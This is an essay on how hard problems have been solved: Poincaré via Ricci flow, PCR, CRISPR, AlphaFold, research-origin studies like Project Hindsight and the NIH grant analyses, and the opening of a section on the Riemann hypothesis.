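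The conjecture is about how to recognise a sphere. On the surface of a ball, one can shrink any loop to a point without leaving the surface. On a torus, a loop that goes around the hole gets stuck. Among closed surfaces (finite, with no edge), only the sphere lets every loop shrink. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the same is true one dimension up, where the three-sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin of four-dimensional space. If every loop in a closed three-dimensional space shrinks to a point, can one always deform that space into the three-sphere? Poincaré remarked only that the question would take him too far afield.

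### Direct attempts

Milnor's *The Poincaré Conjecture* (2000), the official description of the problem for a million-dollar prize, recounts that Poincaré first proposed a simpler test, which was wrong. In 1900 he claimed that any closed space with the same homology as a sphere is a sphere. Homology is a way of detecting holes that refines the Betti numbers. In 1904 he found a counterexample, a space in which each point stands for one position of a regular icosahedron inside a fixed ball. Turning the icosahedron by a fifth of a turn about a corner brings it back to where it started, so the positions along the way form a loop. This loop cannot be shrunk to a point, so the space is not a three-sphere, even though it has the same homology as one.

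In 1934 the British topologist Henry Whitehead offered a proof of the conjecture. It relied on the claim that any infinite three-dimensional space that can be contracted to a point is ordinary Euclidean space. Whitehead later found a counterexample. He placed a solid ring inside a larger one so that it hooked around itself, placed the larger ring inside a third in the same way, and continued forever. Any loop in one ring can shrink to a point inside the next, passing through itself if necessary, so the union of all the rings is contractible. The union is not Euclidean space, however. In Euclidean space one can enclose the first ring in a large ball, and every loop outside the ball can shrink to a point without entering it, but in Whitehead's space, any finite region containing the first ring has some loop outside it that cannot shrink to a point without entering the region.

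The American topologist John Stallings began his 1965 paper "How not to prove the Poincaré conjecture" by confessing, "I have committed the sin of falsely proving Poincaré's Conjecture." At the end, he wrote that the error was very obvious but that he could not see it for quite a while, which he blamed on excitement and "an underlying fear of being wrong". Stony Brook University's *How Not to Square the Circle* quotes both passages. In the paper, he also explained how to translate the conjecture into algebraic statements.

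In 1960 Stallings had proved a version of the conjecture for spaces of seven or more dimensions, soon after Stephen Smale announced a proof for high dimensions. When a loop shrinks it sweeps out a disc, and the proofs need to keep such discs from crossing. In five or more dimensions one can always nudge two discs apart, as one can with two lines in space but not in a plane. Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional case about twenty years later by very different methods. Hilbert had recommended solving an easier case first, and topologists had now done so in every higher dimension, but nobody could make the methods work in dimension three.

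### Thurston's larger conjecture

In the early 1980s William Thurston proposed a description of all closed three-dimensional spaces, except some that have no consistent left and right. He modeled it on surfaces. Every closed surface can have a uniform geometry, which is round for a sphere, flat for a torus, and saddle-shaped at every point for a surface with more holes. Thurston conjectured that one can cut any of these three-dimensional spaces along spheres and tori into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries.

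Part of this geometrization conjecture is about closed spaces with only finitely many kinds of loop, where two loops are of the same kind if one can be deformed into the other. According to the conjecture, every such space can be made from the three-sphere by treating two points as the same when a rotation in a certain finite group carries one to the other. The Poincaré conjecture is the special case in which every loop shrinks to a point. There is then only one kind of loop, so the group contains only the rotation that leaves every point fixed, and the space is the three-sphere itself.

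George Pólya, a Hungarian-born mathematician who wrote about how people solve problems, observed that a more ambitious plan may have a better chance of success. He called this the inventor's paradox. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Knowing only that the sum is some square does not show that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives another square. The stronger claim that the sum is n² is easier to prove, because adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

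Thurston's claim was easier to work on than Poincaré's for a similar reason. In a congress lecture recorded in TIB AV-Portal's *The Poincaré Conjecture*, Hamilton recalled how James Eells, a geometer at Cornell, had explained the difficulty with Poincaré's conjecture. It assumes that a space has no topological features to detect, which leaves topologists with nowhere to start. Geometrization predicts a uniform geometry, which mathematicians can look for. It also applies to infinitely many known spaces, so they could test it and prove parts of it. Apart from the sphere, the Poincaré conjecture concerns only possible counterexamples, which do not exist if it is true.

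However, the partial results did not include Poincaré's case. In 2000 Milnor reported that mathematicians understood six of the eight geometries well and had made much progress on a seventh, but that the eighth, the geometry of the sphere, was "largely untouched". A larger statement is also not always easier to prove. Grothendieck's standard conjectures would have implied the result he wanted, but Deligne had to prove it without them.

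### Ricci flow

One way to find a uniform geometry is to start with an arbitrary one and even it out. The metric g of a space is the rule that gives its lengths and distances. The Ricci curvature, Ric, measures for each direction whether paths that set out side by side tend to come together, as lines of longitude do, or to spread apart. Hamilton's equation, called the Ricci flow, changes the metric over time:

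∂g/∂t = −2 Ric.

Distances shrink in directions of positive curvature and grow in directions of negative curvature. Curvature tends to spread out over the space, much as heat spreads along a rod.

The round three-sphere is the simplest case. If its radius is r, its metric is r² times the metric of the sphere of radius 1. Its Ricci curvature is 2g/r², which is twice the metric of the sphere of radius 1 whatever r is. The equation therefore reduces to d(r²)/dt = −4, and its solution is

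r² = r₀² − 4t,

where r₀ is the starting radius. The sphere stays round and vanishes at t = r₀²/4. With a radius of 2 it lasts until t = 1, and with a radius of 1 only until t = 1/4. To see whether another space is becoming round, one has to keep enlarging it as it shrinks.

Hamilton was imitating a method Eells and Joseph Sampson had published in 1964, which gradually deforms a map between two spaces into an ideal one. In a 2022 interview excerpted in MacTutor's *The Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*, he said he had first tried to build an energy from the first derivatives of the metric, but found that they are zero in any meaningful sense. Second derivatives give curvature, and of the available kinds only the Ricci curvature has the same form as the metric. He decided to start with three dimensions, although someone told him to start with two and give up if he could not do that. In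 three dimensions the Ricci curvature determines the rest of the curvature.

Hamilton (1982), in *Three-Manifolds with Positive Ricci Curvature*, proved that if a closed three-dimensional space has a metric with positive Ricci curvature everywhere, the flow, with rescaling, turns that metric into one of constant positive curvature. He showed that the curvature stays positive and becomes nearly the same in every direction at each point, and nearly the same at distant points. So any space of this kind in which every loop can be shrunk to a point is a three-sphere. The proof did not cover spaces that start with negative curvature somewhere.

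In those spaces, parts of the metric can shrink to nothing while the rest is still large. If two three-spheres of radius 2 are joined by a long neck whose cross-section is an ordinary sphere of radius 1/2, the equation gives the neck a squared radius of 1/4 − 2t at time t. The neck closes at about t = 1/8, when the two ends still have a radius of about 1.87. On a dumbbell-shaped surface, the neck's cross-section is a circle, which has no curvature of its own, and the neck widens, so the two-dimensional case would not have prepared Hamilton for this problem.

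Shing-Tung Yau pointed out that such pinching could be useful, because it would break a space into simpler pieces, much as Thurston's conjecture requires. Hamilton developed a procedure called surgery, which stops the flow just before a neck closes, cuts the neck, covers the two ends with round caps, and restarts the flow. In the 1990s he made this work for certain four-dimensional spaces, and in 1999 he published a programme for proving geometrization in the same way.

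### What Perelman added

For his programme, Hamilton needed to list every way a singularity can form in three dimensions. To study a singularity, he magnified the region around it more and more as the critical time approached and looked for a limiting shape. He could not guarantee that one existed without ruling out collapse, in which a space becomes very thin in some direction while its curvature stays small. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a very thin tube has no curvature but looks like a line from a distance. He also could not exclude one limiting shape that has no spherical neck to cut. It is the product of a line with the cigar, a surface that is rounded at one end and extends forever as a tube.

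Perelman (2002), in *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, solved both problems with a quantity that never decreases. In three dimensions it is

W = ∫ [τ(R + |∇f|²) + f − 3] u dV.

Here R is the scalar curvature, which adds up the Ricci curvatures in three perpendicular directions, and u = (4πτ)^(−3/2) e^(−f) is a density spread over the space with a total of 1. The number τ is the square of the length scale under study and decreases as time passes. If the metric follows the Ricci flow and u follows a matching equation, then

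dW/dt = 2τ ∫ |Ric + ∇∇f − g/(2τ)|² u dV,

which cannot be negative, because the integrand is a square times a density. Perelman related W to the entropy of statistical physics.

Suppose the space is collapsing as the flow approaches some finite time. It then contains balls of radius r whose curvature is at most 1/r² but whose volume is a tiny fraction of r³. We can choose u to be concentrated almost entirely inside such a ball. Since u must total 1, it is very large in so small a volume, which makes f very negative and W too. W never decreases, so it must have been at least as negative at the start. But W can only be so negative for the starting metric and the relevant scales, so no such balls exist. This also excludes the cigar, because the space is almost flat far along its tube, but one of its three directions is a circle of fixed length. The volume of a large ball there grows like r²,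 so it becomes a vanishing fraction of r³.

Hamilton said in his lecture that he had "clawed by [his] fingernails" to rule out collapse in a few special cases. Perelman ruled it out in every dimension, with no assumption about curvature. This let him describe the regions of high curvature in three dimensions well enough to perform surgery on any closed space. He also had to show that the surgeries do not come closer and closer together until the process stalls.

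These results led to geometrization. The Poincaré conjecture is a special case, but one can prove it without the hardest part of the analysis, which concerns what happens to other spaces after a very long time. In a third paper, from July 2003, Perelman showed that if every loop in a space can be shrunk to a point, the flow with surgery makes the whole space vanish in finite time, as the round sphere does. Tao, in *Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture*, notes that only finitely many separate spheres ever appear in this case. Undoing the surgeries recovers the original space by joining these spheres with tubes, and three-spheres joined by tubes form another three-sphere.

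Experts were cautious at first because there had been so many false proofs. Milnor (2003) wrote in *The Poincaré Conjecture 99 Years Later* that nobody would be convinced until people had explained and checked all the details. Other mathematicians did so over the next few years.

### When Hamilton began aiming at the conjecture

Hamilton's own accounts suggest that he had the Poincaré conjecture in mind before he had the Ricci flow. In *2009 Steele Prizes* (Notices of the AMS, 2009), he wrote that Eells, whom he met on arriving at Cornell in 1966, was the first to suggest that he use analysis to prove the conjecture, and so in the 1970s Hamilton started thinking about a flow that would even out curvature. The congress lecture gives the same account and adds that about ten years passed before he thought seriously about it. In a 2011 account for the Shaw Prize, he said that he had begun work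 on the Ricci flow by the mid-1970s.

All these statements date from after Perelman's success, when it was natural to remember the conjecture as the goal. The only evidence from the time is weaker. In the introduction to his 1982 paper, Hamilton mentions the Poincaré conjecture because, together with another unproved conjecture, it would have implied his theorem, but he does not say that he hopes to prove it. In the 2022 interview he gave a more casual reason for starting. His motorboat used a lot of petrol during the oil crisis, and he needed an idea for a grant proposal, which failed. He added that proving the Poincaré conjecture this way "seemed nearly impossible" at the time.

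The accounts are compatible, since Hamilton could have kept the problem in mind while thinking it out of reach. He most likely saw the conjecture as a distant hope in the 1970s and a definite goal soon after 1982, when Yau told him about the necks. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Richard Hamilton*, the citation for a 2003 award, goes further, saying that he conceived his work as an approach to both Poincaré's conjecture and Thurston's. This cannot be quite right if he began in the mid-1970s, because Thurston had not yet proposed his conjecture.

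Perelman's aim is clearer. In the introduction to his first paper, he says that he is carrying out details of Hamilton's programme, and he refers to geometrization but not to Poincaré by name. Hamilton says in his account for the Shaw Prize that he had personally explained the programme to Perelman and stressed the importance of avoiding collapse.

Perelman was aiming at the Poincaré conjecture through the larger conjecture, and Hamilton, who made the main tool, probably was too. Others supplied ideas without that aim. Eells and Sampson had been studying maps, and Peter Li and Yau had found inequalities for the ordinary heat equation that Hamilton adapted to the Ricci flow. Physicists had discovered the flow independently in quantum field theory, and Perelman wrote that this connection suggested the flow should always move a space towards higher values of some quantity. He devised the final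 steps himself, although his entropy applies far beyond this problem. When he refused the million-dollar prize, he said that his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's.

By the time Hamilton began, direct work in topology had produced Whitehead's strange space, translations of the conjecture into algebra, and proofs in dimensions five and above, but no proof in dimension three. Eells's reason for turning to analysis was that topologists had nothing to work with. Dunwoody (2025), in *A Short Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture*, has since offered a new topological proof, based on an attempt he had abandoned after people found errors in it in 2002. He reports having filled a gap in an earlier version of the new paper. If specialists confirm the proof, topologists had more to work with than Eells thought.

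## Biology and medicine since 1950: case histories and attempts to count them

Biologists and doctors have made enough useful discoveries since 1950 for people to try counting them by origin, which is not possible for the few central problems solved in mathematics. The counts disagree badly, and the reasons are easier to follow after three cases: a method for copying DNA, a method for editing it, and the prediction of how proteins fold.

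### PCR and a bacterium from a hot spring

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. A DNA molecule has two strands, and the sequence of chemical letters on one determines the sequence on the other. Heating the DNA to about 95 °C separates the strands. When the mixture cools, two short pieces of synthetic DNA, the primers, attach at the ends of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase extends each primer by copying the strand it is attached to. Each round of heating and cooling can double the number of copies of the stretch, so thirty rounds can multiply the original by 2³⁰, about a billion.

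In the mid-1960s Thomas Brock, a microbiologist at Indiana University, wanted a simple natural system for studying the ecology of microbes. Hot springs suited him because each spot keeps a fairly steady temperature. In 1966 he and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, grew a bacterium from Mushroom Spring in Yellowstone National Park, and in 1969 they named it *Thermus aquaticus*. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, earlier searches had missed such bacteria because microbiologists looked for heat-loving species at 55 °C, while many of those in Brock's springs need more than 70 °C to flourish. The first report on the bacterium's polymerase, in 1976, came out of a master's project, and *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* remarks that nobody then foresaw how famous the enzyme would become.

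In 1971, Har Gobind Khorana and colleagues proposed copying genes by repeatedly separating the strands, attaching primers and extending them, as *A Novel Continuous-Flow PCR Microdevice Operated by a Single Heat Source* recounts. Primers were then very laborious to make, and the group did not turn the proposal into a routine method. Kary Mullis of Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company, had the same idea in 1983 while thinking about how to detect a single changed letter in a person's DNA. He and his colleagues published it in 1985 as part of a test for sickle-cell anaemia.

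Their polymerase came from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and each heating destroyed it, so someone had to add fresh enzyme in every cycle. According to the case study *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*, the Cetus group tested several heat-loving species before settling on *Thermus aquaticus*, and a team under David Gelfand and Susanna Stoffel purified its enzyme with three weeks of overtime. One dose lasted for the whole reaction, so a machine could run the cycles by changing the temperature. The primers could also attach at a higher temperature, where they are less likely to stick to the wrong sequence. According to *Extremophiles and biotechnology*, automated PCR would have been impossible without heat-stable enzymes, and royalties on PCR have exceeded $2 billion.

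Brock's site, Pleasant Valley Conservancy (2017), fairly describes the work as basic research that happened to lead to a major application. But the enzyme came to be used in PCR through a deliberate search by people who knew exactly which property they needed. They might have found a substitute even if Brock had never gone to Yellowstone. Biologists have since isolated *Thermus aquaticus* from hot tap water, and a 1974 conference abstract already described the polymerase of a related species. But without Brock, the searchers might first have had to learn that bacteria thrive at high temperatures.

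PCR also doesn't fit well as an example of a central problem, because before 1985 few biologists would have named copying DNA in a test tube as one of the main questions of their field. Most realized how much they needed it only after it became available.

### CRISPR and yogurt cultures

Gene editing comes closer to being a central problem, because biologists had wanted for decades to change chosen genes in living cells. Direct work had already produced tools that cut both strands of DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the break, it often drops or adds a few letters, which can disable a gene, or it copies in a sequence that the experimenter supplies. In 1996 researchers made the first zinc-finger nucleases, artificial proteins that each find and cut one particular sequence. They worked, but each new target required a new protein, which took skill and a lot of time to make.

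The better tool, CRISPR, came from a different line of research. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene of *E. coli* when they found beside it a stretch of 29 letters that occurred five times, with unrelated "spacers" of 32 letters in between. They reported that they did not know what it was for. In 1993 Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and kept studying them. Biologists later named the pattern CRISPR. Mojica compared the spacers with databases of known DNA, and most of those with a match came from viruses or other DNA that invades microbes. He concluded that the spacers record past infections and protect against new ones. Several journals rejected his paper before it appeared in 2005. Two French groups published similar observations that year, one of which had been looking for ways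 to tell strains of the plague bacterium apart.

Danisco, a Danish food company, had a practical reason to study how bacteria resist viruses. Makers of yogurt and cheese ferment milk with *Streptococcus thermophilus*, and viruses can wipe out a culture. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the company exposed the bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had acquired new CRISPR spacers that matched the virus. Inserting such a spacer into other bacteria made them resistant, and removing it eliminated the resistance.

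Over the next four years several laboratories worked out how the system works. The cell copies each spacer into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and the RNA leads a cutting protein to any invading DNA with the same sequence. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer pointed out that a system that destroys DNA at any chosen sequence could be a useful tool. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier, who studied a disease-causing relative of the yogurt bacterium, found that its version of the system needs a second RNA. The next year she, Jennifer Doudna of Berkeley and their colleagues showed that a single protein, Cas9, cuts DNA at a 20-letter sequence that matches its RNA if a short signal sequence lies next to it. They also fused the two RNAs into one.

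Aiming Cas9 at a new target now took only a new piece of RNA. A 20-letter sequence is long enough to be nearly unique, because there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences and only about 6 billion places in the human genome where one could begin, counting both strands. Cas9 does sometimes cut at near matches, which is still a concern in medicine. In January 2013 Feng Zhang's group at the Broad Institute and George Church's at Harvard reported that they had used Cas9 to edit human cells. British regulators approved the first treatment based on it in November 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder.

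Almost all the work up to 2011 was peripheral to gene editing, but only some of it was undirected. Ishino and Mojica had no application in mind, while Danisco's scientists were working directly on a different problem, protecting milk cultures. The groups that first edited human cells with CRISPR were aiming at gene editing and had worked with the older tools. They succeeded only about half a year after the 2012 paper, probably in part because their direct work on gene editing had taught them what a cutting tool has to do inside a human cell. Zhang had also started on CRISPR before that paper appeared.

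### Protein structure, a direct attack

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) unfolded an enzyme, ribonuclease, and broke the four chemical bonds that link parts of its chain. Eight amino acids form those bonds, and they can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways. Random pairing would have produced the correct bonds in about 1% of the molecules. Under suitable conditions nearly all of the enzyme's activity returned, so the sequence must determine the shape. This posed the clear problem of computing a protein's structure from its sequence.

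Biologists worked directly on predicting the folded shapes of proteins for half a century. Trying every shape is hopeless, because even if each of 100 links in a chain could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. In 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to build a computer that would simulate folding atom by atom. The project led to a successful line of supercomputers but did not solve the prediction problem.

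In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest that takes place every two years. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not published, and entrants predict the structures. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. As late as 2016, the best entrants typically scored about 40 on the hardest proteins.

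One advance in predicting protein structure came from comparing related proteins across species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably neighbours. But if position 10 touches 50 and 50 touches 90, then 10 and 90 can also vary together without touching. Around 2010 several groups used methods from statistical physics to separate the direct links from the indirect ones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used this kind of evidence in AlphaFold, which won the CASP prediction contest in 2018 with a typical score of almost 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 the rebuilt system, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 on all targets and 87 on the hardest.

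AlphaFold 2 was a direct attack on protein structure prediction in its aim and mostly in its method, and it came from a field that tested its predictions every two years in an experiment called CASP. It still depended on work done for other purposes. It uses attention, a technique that became prominent in 2017 through work on machine translation, to let information about each pair of amino acids influence the others. It learned from about 170,000 known structures in a public archive, and most of the scientists who determined them had wanted to understand one particular protein. Success also came only after decades of poor results, and CASP is unusual in having kept a public record of them. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating how the chain gets there, so the physical question of how proteins fold remains partly open.

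### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In 1965 the US Defense Department began studying what its research spending had produced. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, describes how teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft, a howitzer and two sea mines. For each system, they looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked the engineers where each idea had come from, then asked the people those engineers named, and so on until they reached the originator.

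The teams counted "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it, and included only work done after the Second World War. They had about three months for each system and described 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found. Of these, 61% were aimed at the needs of a specific system. Sherwin and Isenson, who helped run the project, reported in 1967 that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events and that 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

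The preliminary results came out in 1966, and President Lyndon Johnson said that year that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time "to zero in on the targets". The National Science Foundation, which mainly funded research without a practical mission, sponsored a rival study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced the research behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping and studying unstable molecules. Its investigators classified about 70% of the events as non-mission research and the rest as mission-oriented research or development.

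Most of the disagreement comes from two choices, and the first is the time window. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight started at 1945, and developers began work on several of its systems in the 1950s, so most research done 20 to 30 years earlier fell outside the window. Suppose that 100 events led to an innovation, 70 of them in basic research, and that a cut-off date removes 60 of the basic events and 5 of the others. The share of basic research then falls from 70% to 29% (10 of the remaining 35 events).

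The other choice is what to count as an event. The Hindsight teams recorded only what was new since the previous system, so they left out any knowledge that both systems used, however important. They also gave every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counted for no more than an improvement to a component. They classed the development of a new material as technology, while in TRACES the same work could count as non-mission research if nobody had an application in mind.

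The Defense Department's report concedes much of this. Its preface states that the project did not examine the role of basic science, and Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought undirected science reaches engineers mainly as established theory, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. But a longer window is not necessarily fairer. A study that goes back far enough will trace every electronic device to Maxwell's equations, which is little help in judging the value of a basic research grant today. The two studies also covered different kinds of technology, and missiles and torpedoes probably draw less on recent undirected science than a contraceptive pill does.

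Hindsight found that four areas of research mattered to many of the weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it were acutely aware of the problems that design engineers faced, so the finding fits neither side's slogan. These people kept a practical aim in view while working at some distance from it, much as Hilbert advised.

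Between 2004 and 2006, Chait, Lyons and colleagues applied the same method to four Army weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Stinger missile, in a series called Project Hindsight Revisited. Like the earlier teams, they started from successfully developed systems, so they could not learn how often research of either kind leads nowhere.

### Comroe and Dripps on medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical scientists, feared that the government would apply the lesson from weapons to medicine. Their response, published in *Science* in 1976, is still a common argument for funding basic research. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reconstructs their method. Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The top ten included open-heart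 surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. Comroe and Dripps then worked with 144 consultants to identify 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Finally, they examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as "key".

They judged that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented, meaning that the scientists never suggested the work had any bearing on a human disease. They also classed 62% as basic research, which they defined as work that tries to find the mechanism behind an effect. The first figure describes the researchers' aim and the second their method. Since only 41% of the articles had no clinical aim, at least a third of the basic research articles must have come from people who did have a disease in mind.

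In 1987 Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific. Comroe and Dripps did not explain how they chose the physicians, how the voting worked, or whether two people sorting the same articles would have agreed. There is some evidence that they would not have, since outside reviewers picking key articles from the same lists chose an average of 8.4 per list, against 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps.

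Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They drew up a list of advances by surveying doctors and nurses, but could not find a repeatable way to decide which knowledge was "essential". For example, steroids given to women about to give birth too early speed up the development of the baby's lungs. Doctors had known of the treatment for some time, but it spread only after someone combined the results of many trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too, and by that standard almost any knowledge might be.

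They used a mechanical rule to choose the research instead. For each of five advances, they collected the articles published on it from 1995 to 1999, took the 5% of works that these articles cited most, and repeated the procedure until they had four generations of articles. The oldest generation went back about 17 years, and between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from these results. Seventeen years is shorter than the 20 to 30 years at which non-mission research peaked in TRACES, and a rule that follows the most frequent citations in clinical articles will tend to find other clinical articles. Their results therefore do not refute Comroe and Dripps, but they show how much the measured share of basic research depends on the rule for choosing articles.

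### Following the money forwards

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) avoids several of these problems by starting from research grants and following them forwards. It uses grants from the NIH, the largest funder of medical research in the world, and patents that companies obtained between 1980 and 2012. A patent counts as linked to a grant if it cites an article that acknowledges the grant, regardless of the disease or how many years have passed. The main advantage over the earlier counts is that grants that led to nothing stay in the data.

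The researchers also needed to show that the money caused the patents, since the NIH might fund fields that are already promising. Each NIH institute covers a disease or part of the body and pays for applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so luck decides which get money. If a research area has six applications near the cut-off, the expected number funded is three. If four are funded, the fourth is a windfall. The researchers measured what such windfalls produced in 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year.

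An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two or three grants. Separate estimates by disease, which do not add up to 2.7, were 1.4 patents for the disease the money was meant for and 2.2 for other diseases. The researchers conclude that over half of the benefit goes to other diseases. "About half" is safer, because the margins of error are wide and using all the variation in funding, instead of only the windfalls, gave 2.7 patents for the intended disease and 2.3 for others.

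A patent is still far from a cure, and the method misses any influence that isn't cited, such as training or conversation. Classifying research by its funder can also mislead. If the cancer institute funds a study of cell division in frog embryos, a later patent on ageing that draws on it counts as a benefit to another disease, although the study was never specifically about cancer. Three of the four economists also found that NIH grants for basic and applied research contributed to patents about equally often.

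In September 2025 Azoulay and two of his co-authors, with Matthew Clancy, published a further count in *Science*. They identified the grants that the NIH would probably not have made if its budget had been 40% smaller. More than half of the drugs approved in the United States since 2000 were linked to research funded by those grants. The count starts with approved drugs and traces them back to research, and a link does not prove that a drug depended on that research.

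Other recent contributions give examples or arguments but no counts. LaFee (2025), in *Hud Freeze and the discovery that changed the world*, reports that *Nature* included the Yellowstone bacterium among seven basic discoveries that changed the world. The Cato Institute (2026), by contrast, argues that the NIH should move to mission research and that government spending has drawn good scientists away from useful work in companies.

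### The arithmetic of selection bias

The backward counts measure what share of the successes came from a certain kind of work. Someone choosing a project, in medicine or in AI alignment, needs to know the chance of success, and one cannot get from the share to the chance without knowing how many projects of each kind there were. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the point:

| | Direct projects | Peripheral projects |
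|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 100 | 900 |
| Chance that each solves the problem | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected solutions | 1 | 4.5 |
| Share of all solutions | 18% | 82% |

In this example, peripheral projects make up 90% of the total and supply 82% of the solutions, but a direct project is twice as likely to succeed. A historian would be right to report that most solutions came from peripheral work, but a student who chose a peripheral project for that reason would halve the chance of solving the problem. Peripheral projects would be the better choice only if they supplied more than 90% of the solutions.

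The same reasoning applies to the finding that 41% of key articles had no clinical aim. If a quarter of all relevant articles had no clinical aim, they were about twice as likely to be key as articles that had one. If half had none, they were about 30% less likely to be key. Comroe and Dripps did not estimate this proportion, so their result is compatible with either.

Two of the studies allow a rough comparison. The Defense Department estimated that between 1945 and 1963 the military spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other agencies spent about $7 billion. The military had paid for 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons, about four times as much per dollar as the other funders. Some of this advantage comes from the rules that excluded older science, but it is what one would expect if research usually helps most with the problem it is meant for.

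The NIH figures suggest something similar. Suppose, again for illustration, that 21 diseases receive equal funding, and that the 2.2 patents that cross over from each $10 million are spread evenly among the 20 other diseases, giving each 0.11 patents. Money meant for a given disease is then about 13 times as productive for that disease as money meant for another one (1.4 patents against 0.11). But the contributions from research on the 20 other diseases add up to 2.2 patents, so most of a disease's patents still come from research on something else.

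This arithmetic does not show that direct work is actually better. If peripheral projects in the table each had a 2% chance, they would be the better choice and would supply about 95% of the solutions. The chances also change over time. A direct attack on protein structure had almost no chance of success in 1970 and a good chance by 2018. A peripheral project also usually has a purpose of its own, so a small chance of solving a famous problem comes on top of whatever else it achieves. Brock would have learned about the ecology of hot springs even if nobody had needed his bacterium.

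The table also credits each solution to one project, though solutions seldom belong to only one. PCR needed both Brock's bacterium and the group at Cetus that went looking for an enzyme like the one it contained. Azoulay and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because a patent cites 14 articles on average. They found that $10 million of funding yielded about 2.5 patents when they divided the credit for each patent among the articles it cites, and about 18 when they gave every article full credit. Brock and Cetus could likewise each reasonably claim all of PCR, but accepting both claims would count one solution twice.

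## The Riemann hypothesis, 1859–2026

Biologists worked directly on protein structure for half a century before they could predict it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, stayed open for more than three times as long. In May, Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was trying to prove it. Six months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude had a proof. They reached it through the finite-field version of the hypothesis, which Weil and Deligne had proved decades before.

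### What the hypothesis says about primes

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which has a finite total whenever s is greater than 1. For s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Euler had discovered that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The sum and the product over primes agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about ζ are therefore facts about primes, even though the sum runs over all whole numbers.

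Riemann let s be a complex number. The sum converges only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other s except 1, where it is infinite. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, compares this to the way a short arc determines the rest of a circle.

The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to prove. It also has infinitely many zeros with real parts between 0 and 1, beginning with 1/2 + 14.13i and 1/2 − 14.13i. From here on, "zero" means one of these. Riemann thought it very probable that they all have real part exactly 1/2. They would then all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line.

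To see what this has to do with primes, let ψ(x) be the total of log p over all powers of primes p up to x. The prime powers up to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so ψ(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.83. Hans von Mangoldt proved, following Riemann, that

ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − log 2π − ½ log(1 − x⁻²),

where the sum runs over all the zeros ρ. If ρ has real part β, then x^ρ has size x^β and keeps turning around 0 as x grows. Each pair of zeros therefore adds a wave to ψ, and the height of the wave grows like x^β. Zeros on the critical line give waves that grow like √x. A single zero with β = 0.9 would give a wave that eventually dwarfs all of these.

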